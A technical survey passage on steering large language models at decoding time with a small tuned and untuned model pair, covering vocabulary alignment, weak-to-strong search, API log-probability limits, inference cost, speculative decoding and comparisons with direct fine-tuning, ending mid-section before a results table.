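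When DeePEn averaged the best two models for each test, it beat the better one on all six benchmarks, by 1.4 to 2.7 points. It scored 55.4% on GSM8K, compared with 18.5% for edit distance, and it also wrote "Massachusetts" and "Sunset Boulevard" correctly. But the search never quite reaches its target, and running it for longer eventually makes the answers worse. The best step size varied between benchmarks. Over 30% of tokens have no close neighbour. The softmax on each row protects these tokens, and removing it eliminated most or all of the gain.

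DeePEn cannot use the three-model sum directly. An average of probabilities is always positive, but $r_{\text{large}} + r_{\text{tuned}} - r_{\text{base}}$ can have negative entries, for which the KL divergence is undefined. Even where it is defined, the operation adds probabilities, while logit arithmetic multiplies them. The experiments show that matching tokens by embedding works better than matching them by spelling, but they do not show that the conversion preserves a logit shift.

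*Bridging the Gap between Different Vocabularies for LLM Ensemble* (2024) describes EVA, which learns a mapping between two vocabularies using their shared tokens, then projects the models' predictions into one vocabulary. Huang and colleagues found that the released code worked only for models whose embeddings had the same length. This is a serious obstacle for logit arithmetic because large models normally have longer embeddings than small ones.

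Using a union vocabulary avoids the need for embeddings. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) explains the usual procedure, which includes every token from every model and assigns zero probability to any token a model lacks. This is harmless when averaging models, but in the three-model sum it leaves the logit shift undefined for any token that both small models lack. Setting the shift to zero for those tokens solves the problem but makes the method equivalent to exact matching.

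UniTE, from *Determine-Then-Ensemble* (2024), combines only each model's most probable tokens, which avoids aligning the full vocabularies. According to *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (2025), when a token is missing from a model's vocabulary, UniTE uses the tokenizer to match it to a prefix. This resembles the rule in *Cross-model Control* but follows how the model splits text.

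Optimal transport, which looks for the most efficient way to move probability from one distribution to another, appears mainly in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) describes one common shortcut, which sorts both models' probabilities and compares them by rank. Ranks are little use for steering because they do not identify tokens. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, the large base model ranks "1955" first and the small tuned model ranks "Beijing" first, so matching by rank would treat them as the same token.

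Exact conversion can keep some multi-byte tokens instead of reducing everything to bytes. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) shows how to convert a model into a statistically equivalent one that uses only a subset of its vocabulary. If the models share many tokens, generating text with their common subset should take fewer steps than generating it byte by byte, since many words would still be single tokens.

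One can also change a model's vocabulary permanently. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) describes each new token as a combination of a few shared tokens and uses the same combination to build its embedding in the old model. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) instead retrains the model. It gave Llama 3.2 3B Qwen 2's tokenizer and came close to the original model's results on three general benchmarks. For logit arithmetic, one would have to convert both small models in the same way. Some conversion errors might then cancel in the subtraction, but errors that affected only one model would become part of the shift.

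### Choosing a route and noticing when it fails

If every token of the large model also exists in the small pair's vocabulary, exact matching is the natural choice. Skywork-13B's vocabulary, for instance, contains all 32,000 of Llama-2's tokens. But the small models may normally use a longer token for the same text, which would make their scores for the shorter token less reliable.

For English prose or mathematics, when the vocabularies overlap heavily, a prefix or edit-distance mapping is easy enough to try first. For code, languages other than English, or any experiment that measures what the shift does, working in bytes is worth the slower speed. ByteSampler supports models including Llama 3 and 4, OLMo 1 and 2, and Qwen 1 to 3, but not Llama-2, Mistral-7B, Gemma or Kimi K2. Phan and colleagues have a slower byte-level method that covers Llama-2 and other models with the same type of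 tokenizer. Methods that only compare pieces of finished text do not need to match tokens. *ThinkFuse* (2026), for example, encodes each piece with both tokenizers and compares the longest beginning that both reproduce identically, which shortens the piece by one or two tokens on average.

When the mapping fails, the output often contains words missing their first letter, like "assachusetts". Numbers can also go wrong. If the large model has a token for "128" and the small pair writes single digits, then "1", "2" and "8" are equally close by edit distance, and none of their shifts is a reliable guide to the shift for the whole number. A token of one space and a token of two spaces are only one edit apart, so the mapping can confuse them, which matters in Python because indentation determines which lines belong together. The problem is worse in Chinese, where any single character can become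 any other with one replacement, so a character missing from the small pair's vocabulary can get the shift of an unrelated one.

Errors from mismatched tokens are easy to miss on a multiple-choice benchmark, where the system only compares given options. A better check is to generate full answers in every language and format the system will handle, then inspect the matches for the tokens it used. The share of those tokens with an exact match is more informative than the overlap between the vocabularies, since a few thousand common tokens make up most ordinary text.

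## Steering by search when the large model's scores cannot be changed

The owners of most large commercial models show outsiders only a few token scores at each step, or none. A program can then either adjust the few scores it sees or build an answer from the pieces of the large model's text that the small pair scores highest.

### Proxy tuning with five visible tokens

Liu and colleagues wanted to update a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in September 2021 with later news. They used 3,531 multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, which collects questions from news sites, dated June 2022 to December 2023. For each question, the program added the small pair's logit shift to the scores of any answer letters among the five visible tokens and chose the letter with the highest total. They left out the 1.8% of questions for which no answer letter was visible.

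The small base model was Llama-2 7B. To tune it, the researchers continued its pretraining on ten articles retrieved through Google for each test question. They call the tuned model an "oracle" because a realistic update would use recent web pages in general, most of them irrelevant to the test. The training raised the small model's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%, and applying the resulting shift to GPT-3.5 raised its accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. That is about 80 more correct answers, a statistically significant gain.

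GPT-3.5 gained only about a quarter as many points as the small model did, even under conditions that favoured the method. A small model trained on ordinary news would probably help less. Anyone who has the right articles could instead put them in GPT-3.5's prompt, but the experiment did not compare the method with this alternative.

### Training the small model with the large one in view

Proxy tuning trains the small model alone, although the program will later use it only in combination with two others. Consistent proxy tuning, a method from 2024, computes the training error on the combination instead:

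$$s_{\text{steered}} = s_{\text{tuned}} + \lambda\,(s_{\text{large}} - s_{\text{base}})$$

The large target model and the small base model stay frozen, so the small tuned model learns to correct errors in the sum. The weight λ multiplies the effect of size, and the strength α multiplies the logit shift. A drawback is that every training example requires a call to the large model.

Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, replace most calls to the large model with predictions from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values from similar examples and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They first select about 1% of the training examples, skipping any that resemble one already selected, and collect the large model's logits on them to train the Gaussian process. During tuning, the program uses the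 Gaussian process's predictions when uncertainty is low and calls the large model when it is high.

They tested this on eleven classification and question-answering datasets with one-token answers, setting λ to 0.8. In the main comparison, Llama-2 7B steered Llama-2 13B:

| Method | Average accuracy | Calls, relative to consistent proxy tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 13B model, untuned | 55.92% | – |
| 7B model alone, all weights fine-tuned | 85.33% | – |
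| Proxy tuning | 84.92% | 0% |
| Consistent proxy tuning | 86.41% | 100% |
| With the Gaussian process | 86.85% | 1.38% |
| 13B model, all weights fine-tuned | 88.58% | – |

The jump from 55.92% to 86.85% overstates the benefit of steering, because the 7B model reached 85.33% without the large model. In the same test with Mistral models, the small model alone did slightly better than the combination (87.53% against 87.16%). For the Qwen3 and DeepSeek pairs, the large model added between one and two points.

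It is also unclear how much the small model learns from the large one's scores. On a grammar dataset with 8,551 training examples, Xie and colleagues found that the method still worked well when the Gaussian process had seen the large model's logits for only two of those examples. They suggest that the Gaussian process's rough predictions act partly as noise that keeps the small model from overfitting, in which case some of the benefit has little to do with the large model's knowledge.

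These large models were open, but the researchers treated them as closed. The researchers also report good results with Qwen-Plus, a commercial model. However, the method always needs scores for the possible answers, and it can steer a longer reply only if the interface gives scores at every step.

### Which interfaces return log-probabilities in 2026

OpenAI's current reference page for its chat interface, *Create chat completion*, still lists a limit of 20 log-probabilities per position. But the page also states that support for individual settings varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

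Users' tests show that support for log-probabilities varies between models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread from March 2026 on OpenAI's developer forum, one user compared four models. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per position. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives produced a server error. Later in the thread, GPT-5.4 returned 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Logit arithmetic cannot use the chosen token's log-probability without those of its competitors.

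Reasoning can also make log-probabilities unavailable. According to a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, no OpenAI reasoning model had returned them, from o1-preview onward. The user who started *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread from January 2026, got them by switching reasoning off, but lost them again when requiring the answer in a fixed data format. Steering the large model may therefore require giving up its reasoning, which could easily reduce accuracy by more than the small pair adds.

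Whether Google's models return log probabilities depends on the interface. The 20 candidates that LangChain lists are for Google's own interface. In an undated forum post, *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected a request for log probabilities through the OpenAI-compatible interface.

A user may be able to steer one-token answers without seeing any of the large model's scores. OpenAI's reference page describes a setting called logit bias that lets a user assign each chosen token a number between −100 and 100. The interface adds these numbers to the model's logits before sampling. For a multiple-choice question, entering the small pair's logit shifts for A, B, C and D would carry out proxy tuning inside OpenAI's system, on any model that supports the setting. This method cannot steer a longer text, because the bias stays the same for the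 whole answer while the logit shift changes at every token.

### Choosing between pieces of text

Weak-to-strong search needs only text from the large model. It keeps *W* partial answers at a time and extends them in chunks of *L* tokens:

1. Start with *W* empty answers to the prompt.
2. For each unfinished answer, sample *K* continuations of *L* tokens from the large model.
3. Score each resulting text with the small pair.
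4. Keep the *W* texts with the highest scores and discard the rest.
5. Return to step 2 until every remaining answer is complete, then output the one with the highest score.

The score of an answer *y*, complete or not, to a prompt *x* is the small pair's log-ratio, summed over all its tokens so far:

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_t \log \frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(y_t\,|\,x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(y_t\,|\,x, y_{<t})}$$

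For an unfinished answer, this sum estimates how much the expected final quality has risen since the start, so the search can compare answers before they are complete.

The following round uses invented scores, with *W* and *K* both at 2. The user has asked how to store fresh basil, and the search has kept two partial answers, A and B:

| Partial answer | Score so far | New chunk | Chunk's score | Total |
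|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Put the stems in a glass of water | 1.2 | and leave it on the counter. | +0.6 | 1.8 |
| A: Put the stems in a glass of water | 1.2 | or just buy more next week. | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| B: Basil dislikes the cold, | 0.8 | so keep it out of the fridge. | +1.3 | 2.1 |
| B: Basil dislikes the cold, | 0.8 | like most tropical plants. | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The search keeps the texts with totals of 2.1 and 1.8 and samples two continuations of each. B was behind before this round but now leads. With *W* at 1, the search would have kept only A in the previous round, and the large model would never have written the best chunk in the table.

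The small pair reads the candidates as plain text and splits them into its own tokens, so the models don't need a shared vocabulary.

### From best-of-N to beam search

Best-of-*N* sampling and token-level beam search are extreme cases of this algorithm. It becomes best-of-*N* sampling when *W* is 1, *K* is *N* and the chunks have no length limit, because the large model then writes *N* complete answers and the small pair picks one. It becomes token-level beam search on the small pair's score when *L* is 1 and the program tries every token in the vocabulary instead of sampling *K* of them.

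In that second case, the large model's probabilities do not appear in the score, so they affect the result only through the chunks the model samples. A program that scored every possible token could run into the problem seen in contrastive decoding, where a nonsensical token won because its ratio was enormous. Sampling from the large model avoids this, because a token to which it gives a probability of three in a billion will practically never be among the candidates.

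Zhou and colleagues describe sampling from the large model as an implicit KL penalty that keeps the answer close to that model. Choosing the best of *N* samples can make any given answer at most *N* times as likely as it was under the large model, since it has only *N* chances to appear. With *W* = 1, the search chooses among *K* chunks in every round, so after *R* rounds the factor can be as high as *K* to the power *R*. For an answer of 300 tokens, best-of-16 allows a factor of 16, while a search with *K* = 4 and chunks of *L* = 30 tokens has ten rounds and allows a factor of about a million. Shorter chunks therefore let the small pair change the answer much more, which can make it better or worse.

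### GPT-2 steering larger models

The first experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Search* used two tasks in which a program could score every answer. One was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier scored the results. The other was to summarise Reddit posts, and a model trained on people's comparisons of summaries scored those. These scores also determined which answer in each pair was marked as better in the training data.

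Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in two stages, first with supervised fine-tuning on both answers in each pair and then with DPO. They used the model from the first stage as the "untuned" small model, so the log-ratio covers only what DPO changed. The large base models therefore had to learn the format from their prompts, which for summaries contained two examples. These models were GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, none of them fine-tuned.

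The researchers ran the search with *W* = 4, *K* = 4 and *L* = 5 throughout and compared it with best-of-16, which uses the same number of parallel samples. On the two GPT-2 models, which share the small pair's vocabulary, they also ran EFT at five strengths from 0.25 to 4 and reported the best result.

On sentiment, EFT came first and the search second. EFT did best at strength 4, the highest tested, so a stronger shift might have widened its lead. On summaries, the search beat the other methods that leave the large model's weights unchanged by a wide margin and nearly matched direct fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues think that sentiment mostly requires swapping single words, such as "love" for "hate", which a token-level shift does well, while a good summary depends on longer stretches of text. This explanation is consistent with the error from normalising one token at a time, which a search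 partly avoids because it evaluates each token together with at least the rest of its chunk.

The best settings differed between the tasks in the same way. With 16 candidates per round, the search worked best for sentiment when it kept one answer and tried 16 continuations of it. For summaries, it worked best when it kept eight answers and tried two continuations of each, probably because an unpromising start can still lead to a good summary. Short chunks were best for sentiment. Medium-length chunks were best for summaries, because very short chunks provide little evidence for choosing between candidates and very long ones leave few chances to drop weak candidates.

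### Small guides for chat models

The second set of experiments used the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one of its own. The large models could already follow instructions, so the small pair only had to improve usable answers.

Zhou and colleagues took their small pairs from public releases. In one pair, the tuned model was Zephyr-7B-beta, which wins 13.2% of comparisons by itself. In the other, it was Tulu-2-DPO-7B, which wins 9.5%. Each untuned model was again the version after supervised fine-tuning and before DPO. With the Zephyr pair, the length-adjusted win rates in per cent were:

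| Large model | Unsteered | EFT, best strength | Best-of-*N* | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1 | 9.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2 | 15.5 | 17.6 | 19.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | – | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | – | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0 | – | 19.6 | 20.1 |

The search used 16 candidates per round for the 7B and 8B models and four for the others, and best-of-*N* used the same numbers. EFT could not run on the last three models because of their vocabularies. The Tulu pair gave similar results and raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct further, to 39.1%.

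The gains come from the small pair's scoring, not from search itself. Ordinary beam search on the large models' own probabilities barely changed the win rates, and it lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's by a point.

The search used chunks of 100 tokens for the closed model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because the interface had to process the whole text again for every chunk. The paper reports that the search significantly outperformed best-of-*N* on this model, but the difference was only half a point with the Zephyr pair and 1.2 points with the Tulu pair. On 805 prompts, the standard error of a 20% win rate can be as large as 1.4 points. Nearly all the measurable improvement on this model came from picking the best of four complete answers.

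Best-of-*N* also works with chat interfaces that, as of 2026, no longer continue a partial answer. But OpenAI's newer models reject the setting that asks for several answers at once, so a program has to send the prompt *N* times.

### How a weaker pair can improve a stronger model

In a 2023 paper, OpenAI researchers used the term "weak-to-strong generalization" for cases in which a strong model learns from a weaker one and ends up better than its teacher. They studied these cases as a stand-in for a future in which people would have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Zhou and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both describe their results as instances of weak-to-strong generalization, although their large models learn nothing and receive guidance only while generating.

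The small tuned model can guide the large one in the search because it only has to recognise the better of several texts the large model has written. Subtracting the untuned version's scores removes much of what makes the small model a weak writer, since both versions have the same gaps. Its rankings can be imperfect, as long as they agree with the user's preferences more often than not. Llama-2-7B-chat is an exception in the table, because it is weaker than Zephyr and ends up only about level with it.

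GPT-3.5's gain on news questions has a different explanation. The small model was trained on articles about events after GPT-3.5's training data ended, so it had information about those events that GPT-3.5 lacked, even though it answered fewer questions correctly overall.

The AlpacaEval results may also overstate the method's benefit. Both small tuned models were trained on UltraFeedback, the collection of GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the benchmark. The small pair could therefore have moved the answers toward a style that GPT-4 models favor without making them more useful. Two separate reward models also ranked the search first for all five large models with the Zephyr pair. With the Tulu pair, they ranked it first for four of the five and scored EFT higher for Llama-2-70B-chat. These rankings are some evidence that the gains are not just stylistic, but reward models can favor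 the same style.

Zhou and colleagues left open whether weak guidance can help with tasks that have a correct answer, such as mathematics and code. The implicit reward experiments by Yuan and colleagues partly answer this, since their 8B pair improved a 70B model's results in mathematics by choosing among its solutions. But the pair scored whole solutions instead of chunks, and the tuned model's probability alone worked as well as the ratio, so the experiments do not confirm that log-ratios can guide a search through an unfinished proof or program.

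The small pair's score can also guide training. In a preliminary experiment, Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to fine-tune two larger models to write positive film reviews, with the GPT-2 pair's log-ratio as the reward. Giving a reward every five tokens worked better than giving one at the end, and the larger models again outperformed the small tuned one.

### Searching too hard

A stronger search finds texts with higher scores, which are not necessarily better texts. Suppose the small pair's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then, on average, half of the top-scoring answer's lead over the average score is error. If a few texts have extreme errors, for example because they repeat a phrase that the small model learned to favour, a wider search is more likely to find them, and quality can fall while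 the score continues to rise. Zhou and colleagues warn of this over-optimization when *W* and *K* are large or *L* is small.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) reports a similar effect in token-level beam search. The beams typically collapsed, and adding more did not always improve the text. A threshold on entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next tokens, stabilised the search. Wider beams then helped in some cases, and the search took less computation than standard beam search.

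A sensible way to choose the settings is to start with best-of-4, then widen the search or shorten the chunks for as long as the answers get better ratings from a judge unrelated to the small pair. When those ratings stop rising, it makes sense to stop there, even if the small pair's scores are still going up.

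## Running cost and faster sampling

Steering a large model avoids the one-off work of training it, but generating each token takes more compute because two more models have to run.

### Compute and memory

Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, according to the cost model that Erdil (2025) presents in *Inference economics of language models*. The cost of the three-model sum is therefore roughly proportional to the total number of parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the totals are:

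| Large model | Small pair | Total parameters | Compute, relative to large model alone | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | 2 × 7B | 27B | 2.08 | 54 GB instead of 26 GB |
| 32B | 2 × 1.5B | 35B | 1.09 | 70 GB instead of 64 GB |
| 70B | 2 × 7B | 84B | 1.20 | 168 GB instead of 140 GB |
| 180B | 2 × 7B | 194B | 1.08 | 388 GB instead of 360 GB |

The amount of extra compute doesn't determine whether a combination needs more GPUs. The 13B combination does twice the work of the 13B model alone but still fits on one 80 GB GPU. The 70B combination needs a third GPU, although it does only a fifth more work than the 70B model alone.

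Down-scaling, which applies a large pair's shift to a small base model, takes far more compute. With Llama-2, it runs two 70B models and one 7B model, for a total of 147B parameters. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it would take less compute to run only the large tuned model, which down-scaling already requires. Down-scaling is therefore only useful for research.

Each of the three models also needs its own cache, because their weights differ. A language model's cache stores numbers called keys and values for each earlier token, in every layer, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. A small model's cache can be larger than the large model's. Llama-2 70B reduces its cache by sharing keys and values among groups of attention heads, the components that use information from earlier text, but the 7B version doesn't. At 4,096 tokens, the longest text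 that Llama-2 handles, the cache takes 1.3 GB for the 70B model and 2.1 GB for each 7B model. A server generating 32 texts of that length at once would need 137 GB for the two small models' caches, almost five times as much as for their weights.

### Running the models in turn or in parallel

When a GPU generates one text at a time, it spends most of each step reading weights from memory. Erdil's formula implies that an H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, spends longer on arithmetic than on reading only when it generates more than about 300 texts at once. If the three models run one after another on the same hardware, their reading times add up, and the slowdown should roughly match the increase in total parameters.

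Measured slowdowns vary more than that. Zhang and colleagues ran ThinkLogit's 32B model and 1.5B pair on two 46 GB GPUs. Speed fell by 25%, from 10.1 tokens a second to 7.6, compared with the fall of about 9% expected from the parameter count. They attribute most of the loss to their prototype, which calls the three models in turn at every step. Some of it may come from longer answers, since each new token then requires reading a larger cache. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a directly tuned model that also writes long answers, ran at only 9.1 tokens a second, although it is the same size as the unsteered model. ThinkLogit was 16% slower than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

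In *Portable Reward Tuning*, Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) timed EFT on two combinations. Adding a 7B pair to Llama-2 13B doubled the number of parameters but raised the time per token by only 53%, from 26.0 to 39.8 milliseconds. Adding a 1B pair to Llama 3 8B increased the parameters by about 30% and the time per token by 43%, from 17.1 to 24.4 milliseconds. Parameter counts are a rough guide to speed, so it is worth timing the actual program.

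The paper's own method replaces the small pair with a single model. Training starts from a copy of the small base model and adjusts it so that its outputs, added to the frozen base model's log-probabilities, predict the training answers. At generation time, the program adds the same outputs to the large model's log-probabilities. Accuracy was comparable to EFT's, and times per token fell to 27.8 and 22.7 milliseconds. Removing one of two equally sized models should save about half of the added time, but it saved 87% in the Llama-2 test and 23% in the Llama 3 test, so implementation details probably affected these timings too. The method also requires training a new small model, while EFT can use a public chat model and its base.

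Running the three models in parallel on separate GPUs removes most of the delay. Each step then takes as long as the slowest model, plus the time to gather the logits. This transfer is small, since Llama-2's 32,000 logits take up only 64 kB at two bytes each. But running the models in parallel doesn't reduce the arithmetic, the memory or the number of GPUs. If a 70B model occupies two GPUs, each reads 70 GB per token, while a GPU with a 7B model reads 14 GB and then waits for about four-fifths of the step.

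### Drafting with the small tuned model

Speculative decoding can offset much of the slowdown. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) introduced it for ordinary generation with a large model. A small model writes a few tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass, computing its predictions for every position at once. The large model reads its weights only once per pass, so checking eight tokens takes hardly longer than generating one.

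Mitchell and colleagues adapted the method to EFT, where the small tuned model is the natural choice for drafting because the sum needs its logits anyway:

1. The small tuned model writes a block of *k* tokens, one at a time, and the program stores its logits.
2. The large and small base models each process the whole block in a single pass.
3. The program computes the three-model sum at every position and picks a token from each result.
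4. It keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that differs from the combined model's choice, and discards the rest.
5. If even the first drafted token differs, it uses the combined model's token instead, so that generation always advances.
6. It returns to step 1 and drafts the next block.

Suppose the small tuned model drafts "He was born in Beijing, China" in answer to the question about Yo-Yo Ma. The combined model would also have written "He was born in", so the program keeps those four words. It then replaces "Beijing" with "Paris" and discards "China", which the small model wrote only because of its earlier mistake.

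With random sampling, two models could pick different tokens even if their probabilities were identical, so the program uses the same random seed for both picks at each position. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the resulting text is identical to what the combined model would have generated without drafting.

The method works well when the small tuned model and the combined model rarely disagree. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities. In the Yo-Yo Ma table, the distance between the small tuned and combined models is 0.28. Standard speculative decoding accepts a drafted token with probability one minus this distance, which would be 72% here. In a sample answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, the distance was small for most tokens and large for only a few, including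 part of the calorie count. This is only one answer, but the measured speeds suggest it is typical.

The speeds below are for Llama-2 70B steered by the 7B chat and base models. The HH prompts are everyday requests to a chatbot, and the ELI5 prompts are questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The last column gives an estimate for the HH prompts, which is explained below the table.

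| Block length | HH, tokens per second | ELI5, tokens per second | HH, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drafting | 6.0 | 6.1 | – |
| 2 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| 8 | 13.8 | 15.1 | 13.7 |
| 16 | 12.1 | 14.2 | 11.6 |

The 7B chat model alone generates 28.0 tokens a second. Steered generation can't be faster than that at any block length, because the 7B model still has to generate every token. The best block length, 8, makes steered generation 2.3 times as fast on HH and almost 2.5 times as fast on ELI5.

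The estimate uses a formula from Erdil. If the combined model accepts each drafted token with probability *a*, then

$$\text{tokens per second} = \frac{1-a^k}{(1-a)\,(t_{\text{check}} + k\,t_{\text{draft}})}$$

At 28.0 tokens a second, drafting one token takes about 0.036 seconds. A full step without drafting takes 0.167 seconds, which leaves 0.131 seconds for the two base models. With *a* at 0.9, the formula gives speeds close to all four measured ones. The small chat model therefore probably matched the combined model on about nine tokens in ten, the top of the 0.7 to 0.9 range that Erdil found for ordinary pairs of Llama models.

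Blocks of 16 are slower than blocks of 8 because later tokens in a block are less likely to be kept, and the small model takes the same time to generate each token whether or not it is kept. At 90% agreement, there is a 43% chance that the first eight tokens all match and a 19% chance that all 16 do. *AdaSpec* (2025) finds the same pattern in ordinary speculative decoding, where longer drafts either increase speed at first and then reduce it, or reduce it from the start.

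A faster drafting model would help, because drafting takes up over two-thirds of the time in EFT with blocks of eight. In more than 350 experiments with models of about 65B parameters, *Decoding Speculative Decoding* (Yan, Agarwal and Venkataraman, 2024) found that the speedup depended heavily on the drafting model's speed and only weakly on how well it modelled language. A much smaller fourth model could in principle write the drafts, which all three models in the sum would then check in one pass.

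Drafting can even make the steered model faster than a directly tuned model of the same size that doesn't use drafting. On ELI5, Mitchell and colleagues report 15.1 tokens a second for the steered model with drafting and 9.3 for the 70B chat model alone. Without drafting, the steered model takes 0.167 seconds per step. Subtracting its two small-model passes leaves about 0.095 seconds for the 70B model, so the steered model takes about 75% longer per token. The fair comparison lets the 70B chat model use the 7B one for drafting too. With eight-token drafts and the same rate of agreement, the steered model would take only about 9% longer, because both systems would spend most of their time drafting.

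Drafting helps less on a busy server. Checking eight-token drafts for 38 texts means processing about 300 tokens in one pass. At that point, arithmetic becomes the limit on an H100, so checking more tokens takes more time. Drafting also helps less on tasks where the large model changes many of the small model's choices, and these may be the same tasks for which someone would want to steer a large model.

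### When training becomes cheaper

A practitioner who has the large model's weights can train it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that add a correction to them. Merging the corrections into the weights afterwards gives a tuned model that takes no more compute to run than the original. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) likewise lists the running cost as unchanged after full fine-tuning or LoRA.

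The choice between LoRA and steering then depends on how much text the model will process. A common rule of thumb puts full fine-tuning at six operations per parameter for each training token, and LoRA at about four, because it skips most of the calculations for updating the frozen weights. Steering adds two operations per token for each parameter in the small pair. If the large model has *N* parameters, each small model has *M*, and training processes *T* tokens, LoRA becomes cheaper after

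$$G = \frac{4NT}{2 \times 2M} = \frac{N}{M}\,T$$

tokens, counting both prompts and answers. For full fine-tuning, the figure is 1.5 times as high:

| Large model and small pair | LoRA is cheaper after | Full fine-tuning is cheaper after |
|---|---|---|
| 13B and 7B | 1.9 *T* | 2.8 *T* |
| 32B and 1.5B | 21 *T* | 32 *T* |
| 70B and 7B | 10 *T* | 15 *T* |

Suppose the training set has 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in all. One pass of LoRA training on a 70B model would take as much compute as steering adds over 100 million tokens of use. If the small model hasn't been trained yet, steering also requires that training, and the break-even point falls to 90 million tokens.

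Counting operations overstates the savings from steering when texts are generated one at a time, because training uses a GPU's arithmetic much more fully. The LoRA run in this example would take about two GPU-hours on H100s working at 40% of their peak speed. Reading the small pair's 28 GB of weights takes 8.5 milliseconds per token, so steering one text at a time would use as much extra GPU time as the LoRA run after about 820,000 tokens, or 1,600 answers of 500 tokens. With large batches, the break-even point moves back towards the 100 million tokens in the first calculation. For supervised training on a modest dataset, steering saves GPU time only for a trial or occasional use.

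Reinforcement learning changes the result because it takes far more compute. If training a 1.5B model for long reasoning took 1,000 GPU-hours and GPU time rose in proportion to model size, a 32B model would take about 21,000. Steering with a 1.5B pair would add that much GPU time only after roughly 40 billion tokens, even when generating one text at a time.

Memory can rule out training regardless of the break-even point. Zhang and colleagues estimate that fully fine-tuning their 32B model would take eight 80 GB GPUs, while steering it takes two 46 GB GPUs. LoRA needs less memory than full fine-tuning, but normally still more than generation does. *EMLoC* aims to keep training within the memory needed to run the model. It trains the LoRA matrices on a compressed stand-in for the large model, then corrects them for use with the original.

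A third option is to use the steered model for a while, then train the large model on its answers. This is useful when the developer of the small tuned model has not released its training data, as with Llama-2-chat. For a 70B model and a 7B pair, generating each training token takes 168 billion operations, and LoRA training on it takes another 280 billion. The trained model then uses 28 billion fewer operations per token than the steered model, so the savings offset the computation for generation and training once it has processed 16 times as many tokens as the training set contains.

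Experiments with other combinations of models suggest that such training keeps much of the benefit. *Neural Thickets* (2026) combines the answers of 50 variants of one model, then trains the original on answers the variants wrote. On GSM8K, the combination raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 58.8% to 76.4%, and the single trained model reached 74.9%. For the 3B version, the combination raised accuracy from 79.8% to 87.1%, but the trained model reached only 84.3%, keeping about three-fifths of the gain. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026) also used LoRA to train one model to match an ensemble of tuned models. The trained model was slightly more accurate than a uniform average and needed only one pass per token, but it required a second round of training. Neither experiment used a logit shift, so how much of a steered model's behaviour this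 training would preserve remains untested.

These break-even points all assume a single large model. A small pair can steer several, as in the ThinkLogit tests across model families, whereas LoRA matrices fit only the model they were trained on. Chijiwa and colleagues similarly note that direct fine-tuning has to start again each time a newer base model replaces an old one. A team that changes its large model every few months would therefore have to reach the break-even point before each change for training the large model to be cheaper.

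## Measuring how close the result comes to direct fine-tuning

Anyone who could train the large model directly needs to know how much quality they would lose by steering it instead. A fair test compares four models on the same questions: the large base model, the small tuned model, the steered model, and the large model after direct fine-tuning. Both tuned models should have the same kind of training, or the comparison will mix the effect of steering with differences in training. Without the directly tuned model, the test can show only that steering helps. The small tuned model is needed to show whether the large model contributed anything.

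Liu and colleagues summarise their results with a measure they call the gap closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{steered} - \text{large base}}{\text{directly tuned} - \text{large base}}$$

At 0%, steering has changed nothing. At 100%, the steered model scores as well as the directly tuned one.

### Llama-2 with a 7B chat model

The main proxy tuning experiment used the 7B Llama-2 chat model and its base to steer the 13B and 70B base models. It compared the results with Meta's own 13B and 70B chat models, which were tuned directly. Averaged over five tests, steering closed 91.1% of the gap between the base and chat models at 13B and 88.1% at 70B.

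For AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 judged whether the answer to each of 805 instructions was better than one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. ToxiGen gave the model a list of hateful statements about a group of people, and a classifier checked whether it continued in the same vein. TruthfulQA had a multiple-choice version and an open one, in which an answer counted only if two trained classifiers rated it both true and informative. These are the scores at 70B, in per cent:

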